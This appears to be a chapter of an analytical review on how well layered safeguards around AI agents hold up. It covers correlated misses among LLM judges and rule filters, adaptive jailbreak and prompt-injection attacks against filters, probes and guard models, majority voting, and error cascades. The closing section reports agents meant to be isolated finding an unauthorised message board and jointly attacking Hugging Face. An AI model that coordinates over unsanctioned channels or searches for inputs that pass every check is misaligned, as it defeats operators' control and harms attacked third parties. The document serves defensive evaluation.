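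Whether an escalated action should count as a miss depends on what happens next. It should if the software eventually runs the action without review, but not if a careful person reviews it. Anthropic's paid testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, fell between these cases. At that rate, reviewers would stop about 6 of GPT-5.5's 47 escalated actions, giving a miss rate of 8.7%, much closer to the stricter figure. People might look harder at an action that a model has flagged, but Yang had no human reviewers and could not test this.

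Counting every escalation as a catch can also make a check that isn't working look effective. AgentTrust sensibly returns "review" when it cannot reach its judge, so under this count a judge that was offline for a whole test would have a miss rate of zero.

### Half of Opus's answers came from another model

Yang sent the actions to each of the three Anthropic judges in 112 batches and logged which model answered each call. The older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the batches sent to Opus 5. In 12 of these, the switch followed a refusal. In 36, only the model name in the log showed the switch. The GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older run that did not record which model answered, so a similar switch there would have gone unnoticed.

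The change affected the collections unequally. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the external collection, 50% in the independent one and 32% in the internal one. Comparing "Opus 5" across the three would therefore have meant comparing different mixtures of two models.

Yang does not explain the switch. A documented safeguard may be the cause. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, exchanges with Opus 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 when Anthropic's classifiers flag them as cybersecurity risks. Test cases full of attack commands would probably trigger this. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that a refusal arrives as a normal response, so a script that checks only for errors would miss it.

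Before collecting the data, Yang planned to analyse only the batches from whichever version answered most. That would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so Yang used all the batches and disclosed the change of plan. The correlation between the rules and Opus was close to zero for both versions (φ = 0.05 for Opus 5 and −0.07 for Opus 4.8).

Yang then ran the three Anthropic judges again with fixed versions, and their individual miss rates changed a lot. Sonnet 5 had missed 95 dangerous actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 but raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless ones. An older run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had 38 misses and 6 false alarms, so even a fixed version can give different results when the test conditions change. With review counted as a miss, two judges still came to fewer layers (1.20 to 1.37) than the rules with a judge (1.88 to 2.18).

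Other evaluators could notice such a switch by logging the model on every call, as some tools already do. Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records which model produced each answer when a fallback occurs, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

### Why "no coupling detected" is not independence

A test that finds no significant correlation may have too little data. The rules and Opus shared only seven misses, and the rules and GPT-5.5 only two. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher decides in advance how much correlation would be negligible, and the test passes only if the data rule out anything larger.

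Yang measured correlation here with the odds ratio. Among the actions that Opus missed, the rules missed 7 and caught 52. Among those that Opus caught, the rules missed 68 and caught 433. The odds ratio is

(7 ÷ 52) ÷ (68 ÷ 433) ≈ 0.86

Independence gives a value of 1. For Haiku and Opus, the odds ratio is 15.2.

Yang chose 0.5 to 2 as the negligible range. To pass, a pair's whole 90% confidence interval had to lie inside it.

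| Rules with | 90% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.31 to 10.02 |
| Haiku | 0.56 to 2.32 |
| Opus | 0.37 to 1.79 |
| Sonnet | 0.36 to 1.35 |

No pair passed. For every judge except Sonnet, there were too few misses for the interval to fit inside the range, even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1. The interval for the rules and Sonnet did fall inside the range when review counted as a miss, but not after Yang corrected for testing four pairs. The data are compatible with independence, but for GPT-5.5 they are also compatible with odds ten times higher than independence implies.

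A second test required only that φ be below 0.30, and all four pairs passed. Yang had planned to run the same test on the pairs of judges as a control. The pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed, despite an odds ratio of about 8.5, so Yang rejected the test.

That pair could not have failed the independence test. GPT-5.5 missed 8 dangerous actions and Sonnet missed 95. Even if Sonnet had missed all 8 of the actions GPT-5.5 missed, φ would have reached only 0.27, because the two miss rates are so far apart. A fixed limit on φ is therefore a poor test of independence for pairs whose miss rates differ this much.

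Yang wrote down both limits after analysing an older set of verdicts but before collecting the new data. Yang already knew that the odds ratio for the rules and GPT-5.5 was outside the first limit, but kept the limit anyway.

### Hard cases or shared blind spots

Two judges may miss the same action because it is hard for any check to catch, or because both models learned the same error in training. A differently trained judge could help with a shared error, but perhaps not with a hard case.

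Yang scored each action's difficulty by the share of layers, excluding the two judges under study, that missed it. Yang then asked how much of the judges' extra joint failure this score could explain.

| Layers used to score difficulty | Review is a catch | Review is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rules | 31.8% | 48.1% |

The share explained by difficulty ranges from about a third to almost two-thirds, and the data give no reason to prefer one figure over another. Adding the rules lowers the share because the rules' misses reveal little about which actions are hard for a language model.

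More data of the same kind would not show whether the judges share a habit of missing the same actions. With two other judges, the difficulty score has only three levels, so actions on the same level can still differ in difficulty, and the joint misses that the score leaves unexplained don't prove a shared habit. The score can also count a shared habit as difficulty. When the two other judges are Anthropic models, an action that both miss is scored as difficult even if it is hard only for Anthropic's models.

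Yang tested one specific shared weakness, commands in disguised or encoded form. These disguised commands fooled two judges at once less often than plain commands did, but this result rests on at most three joint misses among them.

### Evidence from outside the project

The strongest test of the result uses RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky shell commands that Yang's project did not write. Yang ran the rules and the three Anthropic judges on it, with 558 commands in the final analysis. With review counted as a miss, the rules missed 431 commands and the judges missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 is total overlap and 1 is independence, pairing the rules with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the project's own collections. Pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19, so combining rules with a judge still helped more than adding a second judge,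 but multiplying their miss rates would have seriously underestimated how often both miss. Many misses coincide when nearly every check fails on most cases, and Yang found that difficulty accounted for much of the overlap.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the study or a reply to it yet. Other work supports the part about judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language model judges, so the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

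The part about rules has much less support, since it depends mainly on one rule set from one developer. Yang also leaves open whether a model that is not a general chat model would fail differently from the four judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it would. It compared language models with two "decision models", a different kind of judge, at grading against a rubric, and found that errors were correlated across the two kinds. But grading is a different task from screening an agent's commands, and two decision models are too few to represent all of them.

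## Seven layered filters against an attacker who adapts

A company that screens an agent's actions with both rules and a model judge may still have little protection from an adaptive attacker. Yang warns that such an attacker can aim for the actions that every check misses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards against this kind of attack. They placed the safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and tried to make it answer 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They then repeated the test on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size that refuses far more readily.

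Security researchers call such an attack a jailbreak. The attacker is the user, not someone who plants instructions in a web page or an email. The models had no tools.

Five of the safeguards can block a message outright. On Vicuna, the share they blocked depended heavily on the attack.

| Safeguard | What it does | Plain requests blocked | Fixed attack blocked | Adaptive attack blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
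| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual surface statistics | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | A separate model judges the request and the reply | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Middle-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in the model's internal activity | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same at an earlier stage of processing | 21% | 0% | 0% |

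The fixed attack added the same prepared text to every request, while the adaptive attack searched for new wording each time, taking the safeguard into account. The middle-layer probe would have seemed effective in a test on plain requests, but it stopped none of the adaptive messages. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filters and probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, so stricter settings might catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

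The other two safeguards change how the model answers. One adds an instruction that encourages it to refuse. The second, the voting safeguard, runs the model on several slightly altered copies of each message and follows the majority.

### Three questions about the same filters

A deployed stack applies every filter to the same message, so two filters fail together only when one message gets past both. Attacking each filter separately and comparing which requests got through does not test this, because an adaptive attacker words the same request differently for each filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that such a comparison conflates.

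Suppose filter A blocks messages of more than 50 words, and filter B blocks messages that contain any word on a list. An attacker has ten harmful requests, two of which the model refuses whatever the wording. The attacker can get each of the other eight past A with a short message that contains a listed word, and past B with a long message that avoids the list. The attacker therefore succeeds with eight requests against either filter alone, but with at most three against both, because only three can fit into a short message with no listed word. Someone attacking only one filter has no reason to look for such a message.

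| Question | Test | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker get the same requests past each filter? | Attack A and B separately and compare the requests | Yes, the same 8 of 10 |
| Do the filters fail on the same message? | Send the 16 successful messages through both filters | Never |
| What gets through the assembled stack? | Attack A and B together | 3 of 10 |

Phi (φ), the correlation between the two filters' records of failure, is 1 across the ten requests and −1 across the 16 messages. A tester would expect eight requests to get through the stack based on the first figure and none based on the second. Three actually get through, which the tester can find out only by attacking both filters together.

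### What two attacks on an undefended model have in common

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard on Vicuna separately, the same requests tended to get past different safeguards. Excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, the correlation (φ) between two safeguards' failures ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 across the 15 pairs. These values look like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

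As a control, they ran the same attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguard, using a different random seed each time. Agreement between each pair of runs was φ = 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. Without a safeguard, this agreement must have other causes, mainly that some requests are easier to get answered than others.

No pair of safeguards measurably exceeded the control. Five of the 15 pairs were above 0.620, but by at most 0.026, while the three control values differ by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore cannot attribute the safeguards' shared failures to a weakness that two particular safeguards have in common. The safeguards still do not fail independently, because φ would be near 0 if they did.

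Much of the overlap is explained by difficulty, the same effect that made separately written programs fail together. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average φ fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. A second calculation, using a fitted statistical model, attributed 83% of the overlap to difficulty. On Llama-2 the drop was only 34%, so the share found for one model cannot be assumed to hold for another.

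The control was unreliable on Llama-2 because the undefended attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, so a few requests could change φ a lot. The values from the three runs were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs the result seemed to confirm the one from Vicuna, but after the third it no longer did. A defence looks best when attacks rarely succeed, but that is also when correlations are hardest to measure.

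In an earlier version of the study, searches against different safeguards used the same random numbers. Two safeguards that had no effect would therefore have faced identical searches, and their failures would have matched for that reason alone.

### Filters that agree because they do nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether the safeguards fail on the same messages. They took the 800 final messages from their searches against the seven safeguards and the undefended model, and sent each one through every safeguard on Vicuna.

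The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked no messages, while the anomaly filter blocked 7, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786. Because the first two passed on the undefended model's answers, they had a φ of 1.000 both with each other and with no defence at all. A φ of 1.000 between two filters would normally suggest a perfect common cause, so anyone who measures these correlations should also run the same messages through the undefended model.

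A high block rate can mislead in the same way. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 messages, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so its results still correlated closely with those of the undefended model (φ = 0.965).

### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the safeguards together and compared the results with a prediction from the separate tests. The prediction counted a harmful request as getting through only if it had got past every safeguard when each was tested alone, and a harmless request as refused if any one safeguard had caused a refusal. The results for Vicuna were as follows.

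| Outcome | Predicted from the parts | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, all seven safeguards | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests answered, without the guard model | 47% | 57% |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |
| Harmless requests refused, without the guard model | 56% | 82% |

With no safeguards, Vicuna answered 74% of the harmful requests and refused 8% of the harmless ones. Together, the six safeguards other than the guard model raised false refusals about tenfold but let through more than half of the attacks. Used alone, the best of the six let through 65%.

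Multiplying the six individual attack success rates would have predicted a combined rate of about 14%. But each of those rates already reflects the 26% of requests on which the attack failed without any safeguard, so the product counts the model's own resistance six times. By this method, even five safeguards that made no measurable difference would seem to give strong protection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions among the safeguards, but luck in the search may explain much of it. Two runs against the undefended model each succeed on about 74% of requests, though not always the same ones. With φ at 0.62, both succeed on

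0.74 × 0.74 + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

Requiring success in both runs would therefore make it look as if attacks on 7% of the requests had been stopped, even with no defence in place. For the four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked together, the predictions were 7 to 9 percentage points too low, about the size of this error. In either case, only an attack on the assembled stack gives a usable figure.

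The extra false refusals are better evidence that the safeguards interact, because the harmless requests involved no search. The combined safeguards refused 23 of the 100 harmless requests that no safeguard had refused alone. The added instruction and the voting both change what the model writes, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

These harmless requests were counterparts to the harmful ones, so ordinary customers would probably be refused less often. But the seven safeguards also refused 398 of 400 requests from a separate benchmark of harmless questions. On Llama-2, they stopped all 300 attempts and refused every harmless request in both sets. Without them, Llama-2 had already refused half of the first set.

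### One guard model and two attackers

The guard model provided nearly all of the protection against the search, reducing its success on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a different attack, in which a language model read each reply and rewrote the request. This attack tried a median of 24 messages per request, compared with 720 for the search.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Search succeeded | Rewriting attack succeeded |
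|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Added instruction | 75% | 7% |
| Voting on altered copies | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |

The weaker attack was much better at getting past the guard model, even with a thirtieth of the tries. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of rewriting attempts (242 of 300) still failed against the guard model. But 78% (233 of 300) failed without it.

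The added instruction, by contrast, did nothing against the search but cut the rewriting attack's success by about two-thirds. A team that tested only with the search would keep the guard model and drop the instruction, while one that tested only with the rewriting attack might do the opposite. A miss rate or a correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the attack and the model behind the safeguards are also reported.

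### How an attacker becomes a common cause

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of ordinary harmful messages, and their misses are independent. Then 1% of these messages get past both. But an attacker can keep searching for a message in that 1% instead of sending harmful messages at random, and once they find one, it gets past both filters every time.

If 5% of all harmful messages come from someone who has done this, each filter misses

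0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 14.5%

and both miss

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 ≈ 6.0%

If the two filters failed independently, both would miss 0.145 × 0.145 ≈ 2.1% of messages. The correlation φ has risen from 0 to 0.31, although neither filter has changed and they still fail independently on ordinary messages. The attacker is a common cause of failure, as a power cut is for two pumps, and accounts for about a third of each filter's misses.

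A third independent filter would help little, as is true whenever failures share a common cause. If the attacker found a wording that passed all three filters, the third would lower the joint miss rate only from 6.0% to 5.1%. Finding that wording might not take much longer either if the attacker can test the filters one at a time, as in EchoLeak.

Alotaibi and Ahmed note that models of redundant systems assume a fixed range of inputs, but that an attacker chooses the inputs after studying what the defences have in common. The 5% in this example could therefore be zero in one month and rise to most of the traffic in the next.

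The attacker can defeat both filters only if some harmful message passes both. Against an adaptive attacker, whether any harmful message passes every check and how hard it is to find therefore matter more than how many do. If software restricts an agent to emailing only the customer whose record it has opened, and no other outbound channel is open, no wording can get the record sent to a stranger.

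### Adaptive tests of agent defences

The percentages for Vicuna and Llama-2 do not apply to agents. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page has to make the model propose a harmful tool call, and a gate for actions then examines the call, not the attacker's text. The three questions still apply if testers count harmful tool calls or leaks instead of harmful answers. The control also applies, and for an agent it means running the same injection attack several times with the defences off.

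Other researchers have tested agent defences against adaptive attackers, though mostly one defence at a time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Earlier evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agent tasks on which Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, the attack success rate against three of the defences rose from 1% or 2% to at least 95%. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition, and together they succeeded in every scenario.

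These are close to worst-case results. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in some attacks on filters the attacker could see the filter's confidence score. They say stacking more filters does not solve the problem, but they tested each defence separately, so their rates cannot show how much a particular stack would help. They still recommend filters as a limited measure against unsophisticated attackers.

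A much weaker attacker can also do considerable damage. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave theirs six rounds of improvement per attack and told it only whether each attempt had worked. They tested ten defences on five models. On agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the attack success rates were:

| Filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
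| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the user's instructions. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task. It succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document asked, which makes a planted instruction look like part of the task.

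Defences that limit actions or track where data came from worked better. Progent and DRIFT, which restrict tool calls, and ROPE, which tracks the origin of data, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% however precisely the user had specified the task. CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data, protected best overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced task completion the most.

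A low attack success rate can also reflect a strong model rather than a good defence. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Ma and colleagues found that the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence.

*APEX* (2026) uses three kinds of adaptive attack, but the attacker again optimises against each defence separately. The results show whether attackers can get past one defence, but not what would get through several at once. To find that out, a company would have to attack its own agent with all the defences switched on. It would also have to run ordinary tasks on the same set-up to see how many the agent now refuses.

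### A design that assumes its miss rates

Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, takes the opposite approach and calculates the strength of a stack before measuring it. CivicShield is a seven-layer design for government chatbots. For an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, Patil assumes that it gets past a filter for meaning 30% of the time, a tracker of the conversation's state 15%, an anomaly detector 20% and a human reviewer 5%. If the layers are independent, the attack gets past all four with probability

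0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00045, or 0.045%

Patil recognises that the first three layers all depend on interpreting language and may fail together. The paper therefore repeats the calculation with a correlation factor ρ:

P = (product of the rates)^(1 − ρ) × (rate of the weakest layer)^ρ

| ρ | Patil's published result | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
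| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% |

Varying the correlation is better than relying on a single product of the rates, but the published results do not follow from the formula. The last result is also impossible with the assumed rates, because an attack cannot get past all four layers more often than it gets past the human reviewer, which is 5% of the time. The formula has the same flaw, since at ρ = 1 it gives 30%, the rate for the weakest layer, when the highest possible value is 5%.

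More seriously, the calculation changes the correlation but holds each layer's miss rate fixed. An adaptive attacker raises the miss rates too. The middle-layer probe, for example, missed 11% of plain requests and all of the adaptive ones. Patil reports elsewhere in the paper that adaptive attackers get past single-layer defences more than 90% of the time. If the three automated layers each missed 90% of attacks, together they would let through 0.9³ ≈ 73%, even with fully independent misses.

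Nearly all the protection would then depend on the human reviewer. If the reviewer missed 5% of attacks, as Patil assumes, about 4% of attacks would succeed. If the reviewer missed about 86%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, 63% would succeed. Patil says the estimates need empirical validation and proposes switching the layers off in turn to measure how their failures correlate. That test would also have to let the attacker adapt to each new combination of layers.

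## Several agents and a vote: from component failure rates to system failure

Patil combined assumed miss rates into a figure for a whole system. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) used test results instead. They gave the same task to three agents built on different models and compared their majority vote with each agent working alone.

### How often a majority is wrong

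Suppose three agents each fail in 10% of tasks, and any two failures produce a wrong majority. If the failures are independent, exactly two agents fail with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The majority is therefore wrong in 2.8% of tasks.

Now suppose a shared cause, such as a misleading document that all three agents read, makes them all fail in 3% of tasks. Each agent's total stays at 10%, so in the remaining 97% of tasks it fails with probability (0.10 − 0.03) ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.072. The majority is wrong with probability

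0.03 + 0.97 × (3 × 0.072² × 0.928 + 0.072³) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4%. This is the beta factor's arithmetic applied to a vote. Adding more agents could never bring the figure below 3%.

The software that counts the votes can also fail. With A, B and C for the agents' failures and V for the voter's,

Failure = V ∨ (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C)

V is a minimal cut set with one member, so the voter's failure rate v sets a floor:

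P(failure) = v + (1 − v) × P(wrong majority)

| Voter fails in | Agents independent | Shared cause in 3% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of tasks | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 9.2% |

With the shared cause of failure, the three agents and their voter would be less reliable than one agent alone if the voter failed in more than about 5.8% of tasks.

### Reading hazard statements for nine substances

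Tunctürk and colleagues studied a system that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical, such as a warning that it is highly flammable. One agent finds the chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, a second turns the page into images, and a third, the safety agent, reads the images and returns the code for each statement. An answer counts as correct only if its codes match the agency's list exactly.

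The test covered only the safety agent and used saved copies of the pages for nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. Three versions of the agent, running on GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, each processed every substance ten times. Three calls to Gemini failed for technical reasons, leaving 267 results. The voter keeps each code that a majority of the working agents report.

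GPT-5-mini never failed in 90 runs, but that is too few runs to conclude that its failure rate is zero. The researchers therefore used Bayesian estimates, which combine a prior expectation with the test results. Because the choice of prior affects the estimate, they repeated the calculation with 32 sets of priors and reported the lowest and highest average. They then weighted the results on the assumption that 80% of requests concern substances with two or more hazard statements.

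| Arrangement | Failures in the test | Estimated failure rate | Chance of ten correct answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% | 69–99.5% |
| Gemini alone | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% | 26–42% |
| Qwen alone | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% | 0.9–1.6% |
| Vote, calculated from the agents' separate results | – | 3.6–6.2% | 53–70% |
| Vote, estimated from the voted answers | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% | 60–89% |

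The vote did much better than Gemini or Qwen alone but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini. Two poor agents can outvote a good one. On substances with several statements, Gemini failed in 10.1% of runs and Qwen in 42.9%, so if they fail independently, both fail in about 4.3% of runs. Joint failures by this pair make up most of the vote's calculated failure rate. A company considering a vote should therefore compare it with its best single agent, as Tunctürk and colleagues recommend.

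### Measured counts and assumed causes

The failure counts were measured, but the calculation assumes a mix of substances, a voter failure rate of 0.1% and no shared cause of failure. Tunctürk and colleagues varied the last two assumptions. With a voter that fails in 5% of tasks, the calculated system failure rate rises to 8.3–10.8%, hardly better than Gemini alone.

The shared cause seems to matter much less, raising the top of the range only from 6.2% to 7.2% at its highest setting, but the formula limits its effect to the failure rate of the best agent, GPT-5-mini, which hardly ever fails. The formula therefore leaves out the more worrying case, in which Gemini and Qwen fail on the same pages. If Qwen had failed every time Gemini did, the vote would have been wrong in about 10% of runs on substances with several statements, or 8% of requests overall.

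The test cannot rule this out, even though both models never failed in the same run and we would expect about three such runs if their failures were independent. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. Seven substances have several statements, so the probability that Gemini's one would differ from Qwen's three by chance is 4/7.

Repeated runs on one substance also provide little evidence about other substances, so the ranges in the table are probably too narrow. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4–33.5% and the calculated range for the vote widened to 4.8–40.7%. This evidence doesn't show which arrangement is better.

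The vote failed once, for a different reason. One call to Gemini failed, leaving two agents, and the voter's rule then required both to report a code for it to be included. Qwen omitted one code, so the voted answer did too. The calculation had not included this fallback rule. A team testing a vote should therefore switch off each agent in turn and check what the voter does with the remaining answers.

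### When every agent agrees

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a design for voting among language models, assumes that two calls fail independently if they use different random seeds. A different seed only changes which of its probable answers the model outputs. If the model has misunderstood the question, most seeds will produce the same mistake.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives some evidence against the assumption. It describes a prototype in which a panel of models reviews each change to a cloud computing system before the change takes effect. A single agent reviewing its own proposal approved 18.5% of unsafe changes. A panel of copies of one model, run with different seeds, approved 21.0%, while a panel of different models with different specialist roles approved 0.3%, or about 2 of 600 trials.

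The comparison exaggerates the benefit of mixing models. The copies all ran on a small, fast model, while the mixed panel could draw on stronger ones, and some of its members could veto a change. In addition, He and Yu built the system and labelled the invented test cases themselves. In a simulation that forced the mixed panel's members to fail together, unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%.

Larger panels do not remove a shared error either. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that if each agent is correct with probability p and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the variance of the share of correct agents approaches ρp(1 − p) as the panel grows. Without correlation, the variance would approach zero, and a large panel of agents that are each correct more than half the time would almost always have a correct majority.

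Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the effect for nine agents answering yes-or-no questions. If each agent errs independently in 20% of cases, the majority is wrong in 1.96%. If faulty shared evidence raises their error rate to 80% in one case out of ten, the majority is wrong in 11.57%. Each agent's overall error rate also rises, from 20% to 26%, but most of the increase in the majority's error rate comes from the agents erring together.

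Someone running such a panel might send close votes to an extra reviewer and accept unanimous ones. In Krishnamaneni's model this works when the faulty evidence misleads each agent 80% of the time. At 90% it backfires, because so many of the wrong answers are now unanimous:

| Which quarter of cases the reviewer checks | Wrong answers remaining |
|---|---|
| Close votes | 9.98% |
| A random selection | 9.41% |
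| Cases where a check helps most, starting with unanimous votes | 6.73% |

Without a reviewer, 24% of the unanimous votes would be wrong. These figures are exact calculations from assumed error rates, not measurements of live agents. They assume that the reviewer errs only 2% of the time, even when the evidence has misled all the other agents. A reviewer who relied on the same evidence would help much less.

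### How an error passes down a chain

Agents' failures combine through AND gates in a vote but through an OR gate in a chain, where one bad step can make the final result wrong. If three agents work in sequence, each independently makes an error in 10% of tasks, and none corrects another's error, the final result is wrong in 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of tasks.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, written by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) for the Gradient Institute in Australia, describes how such an error can grow. In its invented example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units at express rates. The planning agent sees both the forecast and the incoming materials, so it reassigns workers and books overtime. The logistics agent then hires trucks and reserves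 warehouses in three states.

Each later agent does its job correctly with the figures it receives. The planning agent sees that materials for 105,000 units are on the way, which seems to confirm its figures, but that order was based on the same misread chart. Reid and colleagues argue that language model agents tend to accept such input where a person might question it. They also warn that voting agents can reinforce one another's mistakes if they see each other's votes.

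The manufacturer could stop the error from spreading at several points. The purchasing agent's software could hold any order ten times larger than usual, and the logistics software could compare the shipment with the factory's capacity. Reid and colleagues suggest planting the misread figure in a simulation, adding up the resulting costs, and timing how long a manager takes to trace them back to the chart. They give no measured rates for such cascades.

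When one agent hands work to another, its summary leaves things out, even if neither agent makes an obvious mistake. But if a single agent does all the work, its context grows with each step, which can make it less accurate. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models both effects for an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. In its illustrative figures, a single agent's failure rate rises from about 1% at the first step to 19% by the hundredth. Each handover to a fresh agent loses about 2%.

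With those figures, one agent completes ten steps correctly 84% of the time, compared with 75% for a chain of ten agents. Over 100 steps, the single agent almost never succeeds, while a chain of 100 agents succeeds about 5% of the time. In an experiment with one model, Anchan and Sen found that chains of agents taking five steps each beat a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps. They predicted the chains' success rates to within 9 percentage points from separate measurements of context growth and handovers. They also predicted that a single agent does better on tasks of fewer than about ten steps, but did not test any that short.

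A vote at the end of a chain cannot repair what went wrong earlier. The chemical system is itself a chain, and a fault tree for the whole of it would look like this:

```
System returns the wrong hazard statements
└─ OR
   ├─ First agent finds the wrong page
   ├─ Second agent produces unreadable images
   ├─ Voter fails
   └─ At least two of the three safety agents fail
```

If the first agent opened the page for the wrong substance, all three safety agents could read it perfectly and still agree on the wrong warnings. Suppose this happened in 5% of requests. Even with a perfect voter and three independent safety agents that each fail 10% of the time, the system would fail in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 ≈ 7.7% of requests. Tunctürk and colleagues used saved pages, so their figures exclude errors at the first two steps, and they leave the analysis of chains to future work.

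### From a failure path to a risk score

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, try to give each such path a number. The analyst first describes how a failure travels through a system, using seven fixed layers such as data, computation and timing. In their banking example, a corrupted loan document misleads the agent, a delayed review fails to stop it, and the error reaches the customer's application. The path then gets a score for the risk that remains after controls:

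Risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) ÷ K

Amplification covers how far the harm spreads, and K measures how well the controls work:

K = probability of catastrophe without the controls ÷ probability with them

If the controls halve the probability of a catastrophe, K is 2 and the score halves. This improves on asking an expert to rate a control from one to ten, because the analyst has to state how the control changes the outcome. A control lowers the score only of paths it affects, so for Copilot, blocking images would not lower the score of a path on which the user clicks a link.

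For the bank, Karim and colleagues calculate a K of 1.339 and a 22.3% probability of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds, which implies about 30% without controls. The score is 966,412, including a small penalty for time spent in states that nobody can observe. These figures don't describe a real bank, because the parameters are default values, and the researchers say the scores are useful only for comparisons. Their 5,000 simulated runs gave a similar average, 954,231, but the simulation uses the same assumed model, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

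Dependence causes the same difficulty for the framework as for a vote. When one path has several controls, an analyst can approximate K by multiplying their separate effects, but Karim and colleagues warn that this counts overlapping controls twice. Their method scores one path at a time, so they leave systems of several agents to future work.

### Agents that were supposed to be separate

An analyst can estimate the risk only of failure paths that someone has identified. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when many of them attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had intended each agent to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised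 message board. About 700 joined the attack. By working together, the agents reached some goals that they could not have reached alone.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based this on the messages and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Its investigators used AI tools for much of the reading, though they describe these tools as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report. Neither limitation casts much doubt on the main finding, that agents made large-scale use of a channel their operator had not intended them to have.

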